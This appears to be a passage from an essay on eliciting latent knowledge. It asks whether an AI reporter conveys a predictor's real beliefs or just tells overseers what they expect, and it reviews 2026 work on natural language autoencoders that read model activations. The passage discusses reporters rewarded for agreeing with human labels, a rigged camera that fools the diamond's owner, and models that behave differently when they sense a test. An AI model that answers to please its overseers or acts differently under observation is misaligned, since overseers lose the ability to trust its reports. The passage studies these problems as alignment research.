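If he is right, the history of physics and chemistry contains no precedent for an AI that forecasts society without representing anybody's beliefs. Such an AI might predict everything a camera would record at a wedding and still have no variable for whether the couple got married. Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI should also predict what individual people say, so some translation from its model into facts about individuals should exist. But the bride and groom could say the same words in a play, and a human simulator could predict those words just as well.

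### Rewards for the expected answer

The answers of a reporter, a model trained to put a machine's beliefs into human terms, might depend on what its owner expects, because training rewards agreement with human labels. Lavoisier's theory had the same implications for a jar of air whatever Priestley expected. Scientists also have reasons to please their readers, but Priestley's readers could repeat his experiments.

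This reward is hard to remove by adding another. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for the computation they use. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, whereas a human simulator would seem to need the finished footage. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and decides later whether to steal the real one. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter can save time by answering "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the theft happens.

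On ordinary questions, the best current models seem to act on the beliefs they state. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tests how well a single stated probability can replace that estimate. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the full estimate's predictive performance. Weak models did significantly worse.

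This is good evidence against a simple gap between these models' statements and their actions. But the full estimate also comes from the models' responses, so a model could score just as well by consistently answering and acting as a human observer would.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true, so for such an agent, rewarding true answers rewards honesty. But giving that reward requires knowing which answers are true, and in the hard cases the vault's owner does not know.

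### Models that learned our words first

Language models have an advantage over the SmartVault's predictor because they learn from human writing before they surpass people at anything, much as Lavoisier learned about phlogiston before he rejected it. This probably helps explain why text models arrange familiar passages so similarly.

A model that knows the old vocabulary can use it to translate what it has learned, but it might not do so. Lavoisier could have told a phlogiston chemist what phlogiston theory implied about a jar without revealing his own view. Christiano and colleagues think models may become harder to understand as they surpass people. If so, it would be increasingly unclear whether a model's words expressed its own beliefs or predicted what a person would say.

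### Looking inside and running it again

Philosophers disagreed about what Priestley would have said if somebody had told him the truth about his gas, and nobody can test their answers. Researchers can, however, change a neural network's internal state and run it again.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of a language model to put its activations into English. One copy turns a list of activations $h$ into a description. The other sees only the description and tries to reproduce the list, giving $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions that make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The score is

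$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average list. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

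The reconstruction score is weaker evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without giving any true information about what it does, just as a shelf mark lets a librarian find a book without indicating its subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not require descriptions to be true or in readable English. They keep the text readable by training the system on summaries written by Claude, then penalising departures from that style. The descriptions still contain invented details, such as a king the original passage never mentioned, though they usually get the general theme right.

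Editing a description and watching what the model does is a better test, but even this may not settle the meaning. In some descriptions, a model believes it is being tested. Experiments confirm that something inside the model differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this internal difference could equally represent how artificial the prompt looks.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested, among other things, whether such descriptions reveal hidden knowledge or a silent fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but extended training could lower some of them. Researchers in 2026 can learn more about a model than a historian could learn about Priestley from his papers alone, but they still have to check the translation.

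### Eddington's two tables

The astronomer Arthur Eddington began *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) by saying that he had sat down to write at two tables. The familiar table was solid, coloured and fairly permanent. The physicist's table was mostly empty space with tiny electric charges rushing about in it, but it held up his paper just as well because the charges kept striking the sheet from below. Eddington concluded that only the physicist's table was really there. The philosopher Susan Stebbing objected in 1937 that people learn what "solid" means from things like tables, so physics could hardly show that tables are not solid.

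Whoever was right, both descriptions give the same answer to whether the table is still in the room. Physicists have changed their account of matter several times since the seventeenth century, when many began explaining colour and taste by the shapes and motions of tiny particles. People still say that a table is brown, and physicists know what they mean. McAllister describes this as a demotion of common sense, whose concepts no longer limit the content of a theory but remain among the things it has to explain.

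Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know whether the people on camera are really there and living normal lives, or are instead moving pictures, automata, or actors trained to look happy. An owner could understand any of these answers without learning a new physics, which is the best reason to expect that a reporter could answer the questions that matter most.

Scientists left tables and people much as they were when they changed their theories, whereas a powerful AI might change the tables and people themselves. Christiano and colleagues imagine people whose neurons tiny computers partly control. The question "Are they all right?" may then have no clear answer in everyday words. The researchers reply that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so a reporter need not settle such cases.

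This seems right for sudden changes to people's bodies or surroundings, as long as the reporter can recognise that the case is unclear. It is less reassuring about gradual changes to what people want, such as the change the paperclip advertisement causes, because each day could look normal.
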